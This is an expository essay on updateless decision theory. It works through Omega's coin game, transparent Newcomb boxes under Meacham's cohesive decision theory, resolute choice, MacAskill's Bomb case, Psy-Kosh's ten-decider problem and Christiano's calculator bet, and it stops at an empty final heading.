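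An agent could also come to care less about the other world without ceasing to care about it entirely. Suppose the agent, after seeing heads, counts each dollar on tails as worth *k* dollars on heads. It will pay Omega if *k* × $10,000 is more than $100, so even a *k* of 2% is enough. If the prize were only $101, *k* would have to be above 99%. An agent that pays in Nesov's original game may therefore be far from fully updateless.

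### Paying for the sake of a world that isn't real

Many people's first reaction is that the agent is giving up real money for a prize that nobody will ever receive. DiGiovanni defends this reaction in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. He treats how to form beliefs and which quantity to maximize as separate questions, and he prefers the posterior for both. He writes that the world where the coin landed the other way "simply doesn't exist". He compares his position to the view that an agent should commit to paying if it can do so before the toss, but should refuse if it is already in the game and the coin has landed heads.

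An updateless agent can agree with him about the facts. It too believes that the coin didn't land tails, which is why it buys the ticket. They disagree about whether a possibility should still count in a decision once the agent knows it didn't happen.

The usual reply is that the agent would have planned to pay, because paying on heads is clearly the better policy before the toss. That plan already allows for the coin landing heads and costing the agent $100. A commenter under Nesov's post asks us to imagine that the coin lands tails instead, and Omega explains that it would have handed over $10,000 but predicted that we would refuse to pay on heads. Anyone would then wish to be the sort of person who pays, and such a person has to pay when the coin lands heads.

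*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) makes a more general argument. An agent that chooses policies can always choose one that imitates conditioning on its observations, but an agent that conditions first can't always imitate the best policy. So whenever the two methods lead to different choices, the agent that chooses policies does better. This is correct if "better" means better by the prior. But DiGiovanni doesn't think the prior should be decisive once the coin has landed, and in his view the agent that paid has only lost $100.

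The 2023 post *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* starts from this difficulty. Acting updatelessly means, roughly, doing something that is bad from one's current point of view, so a person who isn't already an updateless agent needs a reason to do it that doesn't assume the updateless point of view.

The case for paying is stronger in a symmetrical version of the game. Suppose Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would also have paid on the other side. An agent that always pays ends up $9,900 ahead whether the coin lands heads or tails, while one that always refuses gets nothing. Paying therefore leaves the agent richer in the actual world, and the argument for it doesn't require averaging over an outcome that didn't happen.

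The refuser can still reply that, on heads, the $10,000 depends on what the agent would have done on tails, and handing over $100 now doesn't cause that. This is a reasonable reply from an agent that counts only what its act causes, though that agent gets nothing every time in the symmetrical version. In Nesov's own game, the payer who sees heads never gets anything back, so the symmetrical version shows that a general habit of refusing can be costly, but not that refusing on heads in Nesov's game is a mistake.

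The appeal to an earlier plan is also limited. *Embedded Agency* points out that updateless decision theory only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. An agent whose prior did not include predictors like Omega would have no earlier plan to follow when it met one.

An agent that allowed for Omega may also have allowed for other predictors. Another commenter under Nesov's post invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Suppose an agent expects to meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise. By its prior, paying Omega on heads is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*, so it should pay only if *p* is below about 33%. If *p* is higher, an updateless agent will refuse Omega even when it is certain that it has met Omega and not No-mega, because it ignores that fact when choosing its policy, just as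 it ignores how the coin landed.

### Keeping to a plan and wanting to be bound

Only some agents that refuse to pay are dynamically inconsistent, though people who favour paying sometimes say that all of them are, because they would have planned to pay and then don't. A naive chooser adopts whichever plan looks best without asking whether it will carry the plan out. It is inconsistent because it plans to pay, then keeps its money when it sees heads.

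A sophisticated chooser works backwards from its last decision, as the engineer did when deciding whether to pay for the tester. It foresees that it will refuse on heads, so it can't rely on itself to follow a plan to pay, and it expects nothing from Omega. When the coin lands heads, it refuses as planned, so it is dynamically consistent.

The sophisticated chooser would still want to be able to bind itself. Suppose it hears about the game before the toss, and somebody offers it Nesov's contract, with the $1,000 penalty for refusing Omega. Under the contract it would pay the $100 to avoid the larger penalty, and Omega would predict this. The contract raises its expected gain from nothing to $4,950, so it should be willing to pay up to that amount for the contract. An updateless agent would pay nothing for the contract, because it is going to pay Omega anyway.

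If the sophisticated chooser could rewrite its decision rule before the toss, it would make itself an agent that pays. So would the agent in *Where do selfish values come from?* that stops caring about people who haven't seen what it has seen, which is why Dai calls that agent reflectively inconsistent. In the comments he gives a simpler example. A selfish agent is about to be copied, and one of the copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Beforehand, the agent wants that copy to choose the two units, but the copy, if it is still selfish in the same way, will take the one.

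So dynamic consistency doesn't favour paying over refusing. The argument for paying needs a stronger requirement, that an agent using a good decision rule would choose to keep that rule if it could change it. Whether rationality demands this is disputable, and one can't simply assume it when arguing with someone who refuses. DiGiovanni holds that an agent should always take the best act available at the time, so he sees nothing odd about buying the contract before the toss but refusing to pay afterwards without one.

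One of the four motivations in *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* is meant to work without the stronger requirement. A person who thinks about many possible decision problems will notice that in some of them they would later act against their present wishes. They can then commit, once and for all, to acting as they now want to, before hearing about any particular game. Such a commitment would cover Nesov's agent, which had never heard of Omega before the coin was tossed, but only if the agent had made it by then. It can't help someone who first considers the matter after the coin has landed heads.

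## Two transparent boxes: a rule that uses current beliefs and initial beliefs for different jobs

In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced in 1969, an agent faces two boxes and may take both or only the large one. The small box always holds $1,000. The large one holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Normally the agent can't see into the large box. Causal decision theorists take both boxes, since their choice can no longer affect what is inside. Evidential decision theorists take only the large one, since doing so is a good sign that it is full.

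*Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper 1978) describes a variant in which the agent learns what the large box holds before deciding whether to take the $1,000 as well. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) gives the agent the same information by making both boxes transparent. Once the agent can see the million, taking only the large box provides no further evidence that the million is there, so evidential and causal decision theory both recommend taking both boxes. The predictor foresees this, so followers of either theory usually find the large box empty and get only $1,000.

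An updateless agent usually gets the million, but to do so it has to leave behind $1,000 that it can see, which is a mistake when judged by its posterior. An agent following Meacham's decision rule also leaves the $1,000, but the rule requires the agent to have current beliefs. The boiler example left open whether an updateless agent needs current beliefs.

### The million in plain view

Suppose the predictor fills the large box if it expects that the agent, on seeing the million, would take only that box. Suppose also that it is right 99% of the time. The agent can respond in one way to a full box and in another to an empty one, which gives the four policies in *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*:

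| If the million is there | If the large box is empty | Chance of seeing the million | Value by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only the large box | Take only the large box | 99% | $990,000 |
| Take only the large box | Take both | 99% | $990,010 |
| Take both | Take both | 1% | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take only the large box | 1% | $10,010 |

Once the agent has seen the million, taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 by the posterior, and taking only the large box is worth $1,000,000. By the prior, the best policy that leaves the $1,000 when the million is visible is worth $979,010 more than the best policy that takes the $1,000 in that case. Leaving it would still be better by the prior with a much less accurate predictor, as long as the predictor was right more than about 50.03% of the time.

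The proof that prior and posterior agree in separable problems relied on two assumptions. The first, about payoffs, failed in Nesov's coin game but holds here, because what the agent receives depends only on what is in the boxes and what it takes. The second, that the policy doesn't affect how probable each world is, fails here. The engineer could ignore the probability of a red light because it multiplied the value of every repair equally. But the probability of seeing the million is 0.99 for an agent that would leave the $1,000 and 0.01 for an agent that would take it. Multiplying $1,000,000 by 0.99 and $1,001,000 by 0.01 reverses the ranking of the two acts, and an agent that conditionalizes before comparing them leaves those factors out.

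The agent is certain that the million is there, and a side bet would show this, as it did with Omega's coin. But if the predictor runs a copy of the agent and shows it an imaginary million, an agent that sees a million can't rule out being the copy. *coherent care* suggests describing the agent's knowledge more cautiously, as "I see what appears to be a full box". An agent that gives even one chance in 500 to being the copy, and cares what the real agent receives, then has an updateful reason to leave the $1,000. To set this aside, suppose the predictor runs no copies and relies on a long study of the agent's habits.

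Whether the agent should take the $1,000 when the large box is empty depends on the predictor's rules. Under the rules above, it should. In Meacham's version, suppose an agent would take only the large box on seeing the million and both boxes on seeing the large box empty. Either prediction about this agent would come true, and Meacham's predictor then leaves the large box empty. The agent therefore does better with a policy of taking only the large box whatever it sees. Meacham also excludes anyone whose policy would make every prediction false. Under both sets of rules, the best policy leaves the $1,000 when the million is visible.

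Agents with this policy end up much richer, but whether that counts in its favor is disputed. Evidential decision theorists had long used a similar argument against causal decision theorists, who take both boxes in the ordinary problem and usually find no million. Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, replied that causal decision theorists never had a choice about the million, because the predictor had reserved it for irrational people. In Gibbard and Harper's variant, the same argument can be used against evidential decision theorists, who also end up poor.

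The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that such comparisons matter only between agents who face the same choice. For example, if a dinner host feeds causal decision theorists well and evidential ones badly, the difference in their meals is not evidence for or against either theory. Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* likewise distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions.

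With transparent boxes, who wins more money depends on which agents we compare. If we average over all the agents who meet the predictor, which amounts to evaluating by the prior, those who would leave the $1,000 do far better. But if we average over only those who see the million, which amounts to evaluating by the posterior, the ones who take both boxes get $1,000 more. Comparing winnings therefore can't settle which standpoint an agent should take.

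### From current beliefs to an act

Meacham arrived at his rule through an argument about binding, the ability to commit oneself irrevocably to a later act. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that a decision theory isn't at fault if its followers do badly only because they can't bind themselves. An evidential decision theorist who could bind herself before seeing the boxes would bind herself to take only the large one, and would get rich. Meacham replies that adding this option changes the problem, and that doing well in the changed problem doesn't excuse her failure in the original. His alternative, which he calls cohesive decision theory, is that agents should do what they would have bound themselves to do, whether or not they had the chance.

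For Meacham, a decision problem consists of the agent's current credences (degrees of belief), its current utilities and the acts available to it. An agent that has just seen some evidence therefore enters the problem with its posterior credences. A comprehensive strategy is a function that assigns an available act to every possible decision problem.

The agent ranks these strategies by their cohesive expected utility,

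CoEU(*CS*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *ic*(*w*<sub>*i*</sub> : *CS*) · *iu*(*w*<sub>*i*</sub>).

Here *CS* is the proposition that the agent acts in accordance with a given strategy, *ic* is the agent's initial credence function and *iu* is its initial utility function. The colon is a placeholder that the evidential and causal versions interpret differently. In the evidential version, *ic*(*w* : *CS*) is the initial credence in the world *w* conditional on the agent's following the strategy. In the causal version, it is roughly the initial credence that following the strategy would bring *w* about. After finding the best strategy, the agent identifies the triple that describes the agent now and performs the act that the strategy assigns to that triple.

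Two triples matter for the transparent boxes. They have the same utilities and acts, but in one the agent is certain that the large box is full, and in the other that it is empty. If the agent's initial credences match the table above and it uses the evidential version, the best strategy assigns "take only the large box" to the first triple and "take both" to the second. When the agent sees the million, it becomes certain that the large box is full and uses that certainty to find its act in the strategy, which is to take only the large box.

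In a footnote, Meacham explains that his theory takes account of what an agent has learned. A strategy takes the agent's current credences as input, so they affect what the agent does, even though they play no part in ranking the strategies.

Dai's algorithm differs on this point because its input is raw memories and sensory data. The engineer could follow the card "red: board, green: pump" without having any opinion about the fault. A card in Meacham's format would read "more than 50% sure of a board fault: board". An engineer who had seen the red light but hadn't worked out what it meant couldn't use this card.

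The two formats usually lead to the same act, but an arithmetic mistake can make them differ. Suppose the engineer sees red but miscalculates and ends up only 40% sure of a board fault. The engineer would then fit a new pump if following the card about beliefs, but a new board if following the card about colours.

Agents can also receive different raw data while having the same beliefs about the world. In Dai's coordination problem, two copies of an agent receive different inputs and need to give different answers. Both copies may know the whole set-up, including that somebody receives each input. If their credences cover only what the world is like, the copies are then in the same triple, so every comprehensive strategy gives them the same answer and they earn nothing. Meacham's agents can solve the problem if their credences also include self-locating beliefs, beliefs about who, where or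 when one is, such as "I am the copy that received input 1".

Meacham acknowledges a problem with ranking strategies on the assumption that the agent will follow them. An alcoholic likes the atmosphere of her local bar but expects to give in and start drinking if she goes. The strategy of going and not drinking ranks highest, so according to cohesive decision theory she should go, even though she believes that she will probably drink there.

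### When the agent isn't sure what it used to believe

Standard decision theory's recommendations depend only on the agent's present credences, utilities and options. Cohesive decision theory can give different advice to two agents who are alike in all these respects if they started from different credences. *coherent care* describes this as a real drawback of updateless theories, since a description of the agent's current beliefs and options doesn't include the prior. It mentions storing the prior alongside the posterior as a possible remedy.

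Meacham has another remedy, which is to use what the agent now believes about its initial credences:

CoEU<sub>2</sub>(*CS*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *cr*(*ic*<sub>*i*</sub>) · Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *ic*<sub>*i*</sub>(*w*<sub>*j*</sub> : *CS*) · *u*(*w*<sub>*j*</sub>).

The term *cr*(*ic*<sub>*i*</sub>) is the agent's current credence that *ic*<sub>*i*</sub> was its initial credence function, and *u* is its current utility function. The agent scores each strategy under every prior it might have had, then averages the scores, giving more weight to the priors it thinks are more likely.

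Suppose an agent is looking at the million and can't remember what it originally thought of the predictor. It may have had a trusting prior, on which the predictor is right 99% of the time, as before. Or it may have had a contrary prior, on which the predictor tends to reward the wrong people. On the contrary prior, agents who would take both boxes find the million 80% of the time, and agents who would leave the $1,000 find it only 20% of the time. The agent takes both boxes if the large one is empty, so only its response to the million is in question:

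| Response to the million | Trusting prior | Contrary prior | Average if 70% sure of trusting | Average if 20% sure of trusting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take only the large box | $990,010 | $200,800 | $753,247 | $358,642 |
| Take both | $11,000 | $801,000 | $248,000 | $643,000 |

The agent should leave the $1,000 if it is more than about 38% sure that its prior was the trusting one. If it finds an old diary that makes it 70% sure, it leaves the money, and if the diary makes it only 20% sure, it takes both boxes. In both cases the agent is certain that the million is in front of it, but that certainty doesn't affect how it ranks the options. The diary changes the agent's choice because it is evidence about the agent's earlier opinions.

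The agent needs its current beliefs to complete this calculation. Without them, it could fill in the columns for the two priors, but these favor opposite acts, and it would have no weights for combining them. In this version of the theory, current beliefs therefore determine both how much each candidate prior counts and, once the agent has chosen a strategy, which act that strategy assigns.

This dependence on memory also makes the agent vulnerable to forged records. If it started with the trusting prior but comes to believe otherwise because of a forged diary, it will take the $1,000 that it would originally have committed to leaving. A predictor that foresaw the forgery would have left the large box empty.

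The change from initial to current utilities also matters. Meacham mentions an agent who starts out caring only about the happiness of sentient beings and later comes to care only about money. This agent should keep promoting happiness all its life under the original formula, but can start collecting money under the revised one.

### Acting on credences one no longer holds

Several people objected to Meacham that an agent should do what seems reasonable given its current credences, rather than act on credences it has given up.

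Meacham thinks this is hard to turn into a good argument. If "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility in the standard way, the complaint depends on standard decision theory being right, which is the point in dispute. If "reasonable" means following cohesive decision theory, the agent is already doing what is reasonable by its current credences. The complaint may instead be a request for a reason to believe cohesive decision theory. Meacham answers that we should believe it to the extent that it gives the intuitively correct advice.

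Meacham is right that the complaint doesn't refute the theory. But a defender who defines "reasonable" as "cohesive" also begs the question, so the definitions don't help either side. The remaining test is whether the theory gives intuitive advice, and by his own account the results are mixed. He lists leaving the $1,000 behind when the million is also visible among the theory's counterintuitive consequences.

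He counts it in the theory's favour that it is self-recommending, meaning that an agent who used it to choose a decision rule would choose that same rule. Evidential decision theory isn't self-recommending here. Before the boxes appear, it recommends adopting a rule that leaves the $1,000, but once the million is visible, it recommends taking the $1,000. DiGiovanni, who doesn't require a rule to recommend itself, won't see this as a defect.

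The complaint is weaker against some changes of belief than others. An agent that conditionalizes on seeing the million doesn't conclude that its initial credences were mistaken, because those credences already implied what to believe if the million appeared. The agent can still endorse them completely, even though its current credences are different.

But suppose the agent decides that its prior was unreasonable, even for someone who hadn't yet seen the boxes, because it trusted the predictor based only on an advertisement. Pointing out that the complaint begs the question gives this agent no reason to keep following the prior. Any answer has to either allow the agent to revise its prior on reflection or give a different account of what "initial credences" are.

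### Which initial credences?

Taken literally, an agent's initial credences are the first it ever had. Meacham is uncomfortable with this reading because it seems arbitrary to give special authority to a person's first credences rather than their last. This reading would also let misconceptions from infancy govern an adult's choices.

He finds it more attractive to use "ur-priors", the credences the agent ought to have if it had no evidence. Objective Bayesians think these are the same for everyone, while subjective Bayesians allow them to differ. The agent that believed the advertisement could then correct its mistake, because its actual initial credences no longer matter. The averaging formula also becomes more useful, because an agent that remembers its early opinions perfectly may still be unsure what it should have believed without evidence. It can then spread its current credence over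 the possible answers. Dennis Whitcomb suggested to Meacham a related reading that uses the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation.

The choice of reading can reverse the theory's advice, because being updateless helps only with evidence that the prior doesn't already include. Meacham considers an agent whose initial credences already encode what the boxes contain. If it was initially certain that the large box is empty, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 and taking only the large one is worth nothing. If it was initially certain that the large box is full, taking both is worth $1,001,000 and taking only the large one is worth $1,000,000. No strategy can change how likely the agent initially thought the million was, so the theory recommends taking both boxes in either case if it uses those credences. If it instead uses the agent's ur-priors, which contain no evidence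 about the boxes, it can still recommend leaving the $1,000.

Removing all the evidence creates another difficulty. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, considers an ordinary Newcomb problem in which the predictor makes its prediction at noon on 1 July 2017. In the causal version of cohesive decision theory, a strategy of taking one box can bring about the million only if the agent is located before then. An agent with no evidence doesn't know the date. If the predictor is almost perfect, the strategy gains $999,000 for an agent located before the prediction and loses $1,000 for one located after it. The agent should therefore adopt the strategy only if its ur-prior assigns a probability above 1 in 1,000 to being located before the prediction. Greene thinks this probability may be vague or impossible to specify.

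The evidential version needs no such probability, because following a strategy can be a sign of what the predictor did, whenever the predictor acted. But Greene rejects that version because of its advice in another case, where a medical condition tends to cause both smoking and lung cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Not smoking would be evidence that a person lacks the condition, so the evidential version would advise people to give up a harmless pleasure.

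### Keeping faith with an earlier plan

Meacham stresses that his theory doesn't require willpower, foresight or any actual plan. Other philosophers had reached similar conclusions by starting from plans that agents really make. Edward McClennen's resolute chooser picks the plan with the highest expected utility, resolves to follow it, and later does so even if another act has come to look better. Such a chooser can see the million, know that taking both boxes would add $1,000, and leave the $1,000 because it resolved to, without needing to change any of its beliefs.

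Resolute choice requires advance notice. Greene points out that a resolute chooser who first hears of an ordinary Newcomb problem after the prediction is made will take both boxes, because it had no chance to make a resolution beforehand. The same would happen with transparent boxes. A cohesive agent avoids this problem by asking what it would have bound itself to do.

A resolute chooser may also be unable to resolve on some plans. According to the book chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, McClennen wants a plan that the agent can defend both when making it and when carrying it out. Someone who has just seen Omega's coin land heads would find it hard to defend a plan to pay $100.

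David Gauthier initially held a broader principle. In Greene's reconstruction, an agent should carry out a plan if following it maximizes expected utility at some earlier time. Greene objects that Gauthier doesn't specify the earlier time, which matters because the best plan changes from taking one box to taking both once the prediction has been made.

Parfit (2001) gives an example of how demanding the principle can be. Someone acquires a disposition to ignore threats, reasonably expecting that people who know about it won't threaten them. Another person then has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow both of them up unless the first person hands over a coconut. On Gauthier's original view, it would be rational to keep the coconut and die, a conclusion Gauthier once accepted but later gave up. According to Greene, the new view in Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) is that an agent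 should follow through on a plan only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never committed to the plan.

This test distinguishes two acts that the updateless rule supports in the same way. An agent that leaves the $1,000 gets a million, whereas without the commitment it would probably have found the large box empty, so it should follow through. An agent that pays Omega after heads is $100 worse off than if it had never committed, so it should refuse. Gauthier's later agent still honours some earlier plans, but it decides which ones using its current knowledge of how things turned out.

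In the more recent *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied keeps the demanding version but no longer presents it as a theory of rational choice. He invites readers to make a single "great commitment" to always do, from now on, what it would have been good to commit to beforehand. Someone who has made this commitment leaves the $1,000 behind out of loyalty to their past self, while agreeing that the act is irrational by ordinary standards.

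Dai objected in the discussion under Schmied's essay that this concedes too much. Dai argued that if "rational" is about what one should do, people ought to look harder for an account on which they can always be rational before they set out to make their future selves irrational. Schmied replied that rationality could have two facets, one for decisions and one for commitments. Schmied doesn't fully accept the commitment reading either, and thinks that explaining why such acts are right eventually requires metaphysics.

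The essay tests the reading on a version of William MacAskill's Bomb case. An agent must take one of two transparent boxes. Left contains a live bomb, which will burn the agent to death if it takes that box. Right contains a glitter bomb, which will take hours to clean up if the agent takes that one. A long-dead predictor with an error rate of 10<sup>−24</sup> put the live bomb in Left only if it expected the agent to choose Right on seeing one there. Under the prior, an agent with a policy of taking Left has a 10<sup>−24</sup> chance of burning to death, while one with a policy of taking Right will almost certainly have to clean up glitter. The agent would therefore have committed to Left unless death is about 10<sup>24</sup> times as bad as the cleaning.

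Schmied's agent is terrified because it knows the bomb is real. It works out what it would have committed to, wishes it could do otherwise, and takes Left. A reader in the discussion suggested a different ending, in which the agent treats the bomb as evidence about itself. It reasons that a predictor this accurate must have expected it to take Right, so its commitment was probably weaker than it had supposed, and it takes Right. This inference is sound for an agent that isn't sure how firm its commitment is, and it is another case of ordinary updating. But the agent learns from it only what it will probably do. Judged by its initial beliefs, the policy of taking Left is as good as it was before.

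Schwarz describes binding as turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out a plan without deciding based on its own information and goals. Schmied's agent hasn't been bound in this way. It has to choose Left while fully believing that Left will kill it. Schmied treats it as an empirical question whether a human could keep the commitment that far.

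## Ten deciders and an unreliable calculator: when the same evidence is counted twice

Ten people who want to raise money for the same charity sit in separate rooms while somebody tosses a fair coin. One person at random becomes a "decider" if the coin lands heads, and nine do if it lands tails. Each person learns whether they are a decider but nothing about the others. Every decider then answers yes or no. If they all say yes, the charity gets $100 on heads and $1,000 on tails. If they all say no, it gets $700 either way. If they disagree, it gets nothing.

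This is Psy-Kosh's problem, named after the pseudonymous forum contributor who invented it. If the ten can talk beforehand, they should agree to say no, because under the prior, yes has an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $100 = $550, and no is worth $700.

Suppose Ann, one of the ten, then learns that she is a decider. Nine people in ten become deciders on tails and only one in ten on heads, so her posterior for tails is 0.9. She expects the other deciders to think as she does and give the same answer. Saying "yes" now seems worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, against $700 for "no", so she says "yes". If every decider reasons like this in every run of the game, the charity gets an average of $550 instead of $700.

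With Omega's coin, the agent's posterior left out the world that contained the prize. Ann has only used ordinary evidence to shift the odds between heads and tails, so her posterior still includes both, and nobody is predicting what she will do.

Psy-Kosh was responding to a puzzle in which a coin flip puts 18 of an agent's 20 copies in green rooms and two in red rooms, or the other way round. The copies in green rooms can agree to a deal that gives $1 to every copy in a green room and takes $3 from every copy in a red one. By the prior, the deal has an expected loss of $20. But a copy that wakes in a green room is 90% sure that most of the rooms are green, and calculates an expected gain of $5.60. The same conflict arises with ten ordinary people, so copying can't be the cause. This weakens the case for concluding from the puzzle that agents shouldn't update on evidence about which copy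 they are.

### Private tickets and a group ticket

Ann's 0.9 is an obvious suspect, and a side bet can test it, as it did with Omega's coin. Suppose a passer-by privately offers every decider a ticket that pays its owner $1 if the coin landed tails. To see what Ann should pay, we can list the possible runs of the game. On heads there are ten ways to choose the one decider, and on tails there are ten ways to choose the one person left out, which makes 20 equally likely cases:

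| | Cases out of 20 | Donation if deciders say yes | Donation if deciders say no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails, Ann is a decider | 9 | $1,000 | $700 |
| Heads, Ann is a decider | 1 | $100 | $700 |
| Tails, Ann is not a decider | 1 | $1,000 | $700 |
| Heads, Ann is not a decider | 9 | $100 | $700 |

Ann is a decider in ten of these cases, and the coin lands tails in nine of the ten. If she buys the ticket for *c* dollars whenever she is a decider, her expected gain under the prior is (9 × (1 − *c*) − *c*)/20, which is positive for any price below 90 cents. Her posterior is right, and she would pay the same for the ticket whether she was updateless or updateful.

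Now suppose that the passer-by sells only one ticket to the whole group, and the deciders buy it if they all agree to. Under the prior, the expected gain from buying it is 0.5 × (1 − *c*) − 0.5 × *c*, so the group shouldn't pay more than 50 cents, even though each decider is 90% sure that the ticket will win. Nine deciders are right if the ticket wins and only one is wrong if it loses, but the group still collects only one prize or loses only one stake.

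The donation works like the group ticket, because the charity gets $1,000 once on tails and not once for each decider.

The table also shows where the prior and posterior calculations disagree. In the ten cases where Ann isn't a decider, other people are, and they carry out the same policy. Yes is worth only 0.1 × $1,000 + 0.9 × $100 = $190 in those cases. Ann drops them from her calculation when she conditionalizes on being a decider, but the deciders' policy still determines what the charity gets in them. Including them lowers the value of yes from $910 to $550, the average of $910 and $190. The problem is therefore not separable, for the same reason as in Nesov's coin game.

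Using the posterior does no harm if Ann treats the other deciders' answers as fixed. Suppose she is sure that any others will say no, as the group agreed. If she says yes, the charity gets $100 when she is the only decider and nothing otherwise, for an expected $10. If she says no, it gets $700, so she should keep the agreement. If she is sure that any others will say yes, the expected donation is $910 if she says yes and only $70 if she says no, so she should say yes too. Ann goes wrong when she compares $910 with $700, because she is then using the posterior while also treating her own answer as settling everyone else's. Evidential decision theory tends to lead to this mistake because her answer is strong evidence about what people who think like her will say.

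One participant in the discussion compared the problem to meeting a friend at a pizzeria. Someone who notices a better pizzeria on the way still goes to the worse one, because the friend is waiting there. This explains why Ann shouldn't break the agreement alone, but all the deciders have noticed the same thing, and the comparison doesn't explain why they shouldn't all break it together.

### A ninth of the responsibility

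Ann can keep her posterior of 0.9 and still get the right answer if she changes how she counts the donation. On tails, nine deciders bring it about between them, so she takes credit for a ninth of it. On heads, she takes credit for all of it. Yes is then worth

0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110,

and no is worth

0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140.

These figures are exactly a fifth of the prior values, $550 and $700. To see why, let *n*(*w*) be the number of deciders in world *w*, and let *m* be the average number of deciders, which is five here. Ann's posterior for *w* is *P*(*w*) · *n*(*w*)/*m*. Multiplying this by her share of the donation, *U*(*w*, π)/*n*(*w*), cancels *n*(*w*) and leaves

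(1/*m*) · Σ<sub>*w*</sub> *P*(*w*) · *U*(*w*, π).

This is the prior value of the policy divided by a constant, so the two calculations always rank the policies in the same order.

A small change to the game gives the ninth a more literal meaning, so that dividing the donation looks less like a trick for getting the answer we wanted. Suppose the organizer picks one decider at random and uses only that person's answer. Since all the deciders answer alike, this makes no difference to the donation, but Ann can now work out how the coin probably landed if her answer is the one used. The fact that she is a decider favours tails by nine to one. Once she knows that, being chosen favours heads by nine to one, because a decider is certain to be chosen on heads and has one chance in nine on tails. The two cancel, leaving even odds, and yes is worth $550 again.

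In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) describes two ways to assign responsibility when a policy needs a unanimous vote from identical copies. Under divided responsibility, each of two copies is responsible for half of the result, which he suggests could be called the position of causal decision theory. Under total responsibility, each copy is responsible for the whole result, because the policy would have failed if that copy had voted differently. He links this view to evidential decision theory.

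Armstrong notes that agents can disagree about both responsibility and probability and still make the same decisions. One agent might double the odds of a world because it contains two copies of the agent, then take half the responsibility there, while another might leave the odds alone and take full responsibility. The doubling and halving cancel, as Ann's factors of nine do.

But his result doesn't carry over to Psy-Kosh's problem unchanged. He compares two rules for self-locating belief, only one of which favours worlds with more copies. Ten people take part in Psy-Kosh's game however the coin lands, so both rules give a decider a posterior of 0.9 if they count all ten. Combining that posterior with total responsibility produces the mistaken $910. Total responsibility works here only with the probability Ann had before she learned that she was a decider.

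Armstrong's own theory has the same difficulty. His agents find every decision linked to theirs, act as if they controlled all of them at once, and use what he calls the objective probabilities of the worlds, which he defines as the stated prior probabilities updated in the usual way on what the agent has observed. Taken literally, the theory gives Ann a probability of 0.9 and responsibility for the whole donation. It avoids the mistake by also stipulating that decisions include commitments made in advance. If the ten can commit before they learn who the deciders are, they will commit to saying no.

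### Who shares the responsibility

Ann also needs to know how many people to divide the donation among, and giving the same answer as her isn't enough to be counted. Armstrong points out that an agent and a stranger in the street would both pick up a £20 note, but if the agent left it, the stranger would still pick it up. A copy of the agent would leave it too, because whatever made the agent leave it would also affect the copy. Armstrong counts two decisions as linked when both agents can prove that they will decide alike, even after accounting for their knowledge of the link.

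Agents who aren't exact copies can also meet this condition, and in his example whether they do depends on the price of a coupon. Suppose one agent exists if a coin lands heads and two if it lands tails, all raising money for the same cause. Each can buy a coupon that pays £1 on tails. On tails, one of the two dislikes trading so much that buying costs her an extra 5p. On heads, the single agent is equally likely to share this dislike or not.

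At a price of 60p, an agent who assumes that the decisions are linked expects to gain 0.5 × (−£0.60 + 2 × £0.40) = 10p from buying. The other agent, who dislikes trading, still expects to gain 5p. Both buy, so the assumption turns out to be true. At 66p, the first agent would expect to gain 1p and the second to lose 4p. Only the first would buy, so the assumption would be false. Armstrong's agents accept that their decisions are linked only if accepting it would make it true.

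Psy-Kosh's deciders are ten different people, and some may have private reasons for their answers. Ann should therefore divide by the number of deciders whose answers vary with hers, which could be lower than nine. If it is lower, she also has to allow for the possibility that the deciders disagree and the charity gets nothing.

### The calculator bet

Paul Christiano's calculator bet leads to the same mistake even when every chooser wins or loses separately. An agent assigns 50% probability to a mathematical statement, X, such as a claim about the remainders of two large numbers. It types X into a calculator that gives the wrong answer at random 1% of the time, and the calculator displays "true". Somebody then offers the agent a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if X is false. An agent that is 99% sure of X should refuse, since the expected value of the bet is 0.99 × $1 − 0.01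 × $1,000 = −$9.01.

Now suppose the universe is so large that *N* copies of the agent are using calculators like this one, and every copy whose display shows "true" gets the same offer. The agent cares about the copies' total winnings. X is a mathematical statement, so it is either true for all the copies or false for all of them, but each calculator makes errors independently.

An agent that updates and then applies evidential decision theory reasons as follows. Its posterior for X is 99%. If X is true, 0.99*N* copies have seen "true", and they will all bet if it does, winning $0.99*N* between them. If X is false, only 0.01*N* copies have seen "true", and they will lose $10*N* between them. The bet seems to be worth

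0.99 × $0.99*N* − 0.01 × $10*N* = $0.88*N*,

so the agent accepts. It would go on accepting until the possible loss reached $9,801, which makes sense for a single bettor only if X is at least 99.99% likely.

By the prior, the same policy is worth

0.5 × $0.99*N* − 0.5 × $10*N* = −$4.505*N*,

so the copies should refuse. The loss at which they would break even is $99, the figure for a bettor who is 99% sure.

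The agent has used the calculator's reliability twice. It first used the display to raise the probability of X from 50% to 99%. Then, when adding up the winnings, it counted 99 times as many copies in the world where X is true as in the world where X is false. There are more copies there only because the calculator is more likely to display "true" when X is true, and the 99% probability already reflects that.

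### One factor too many

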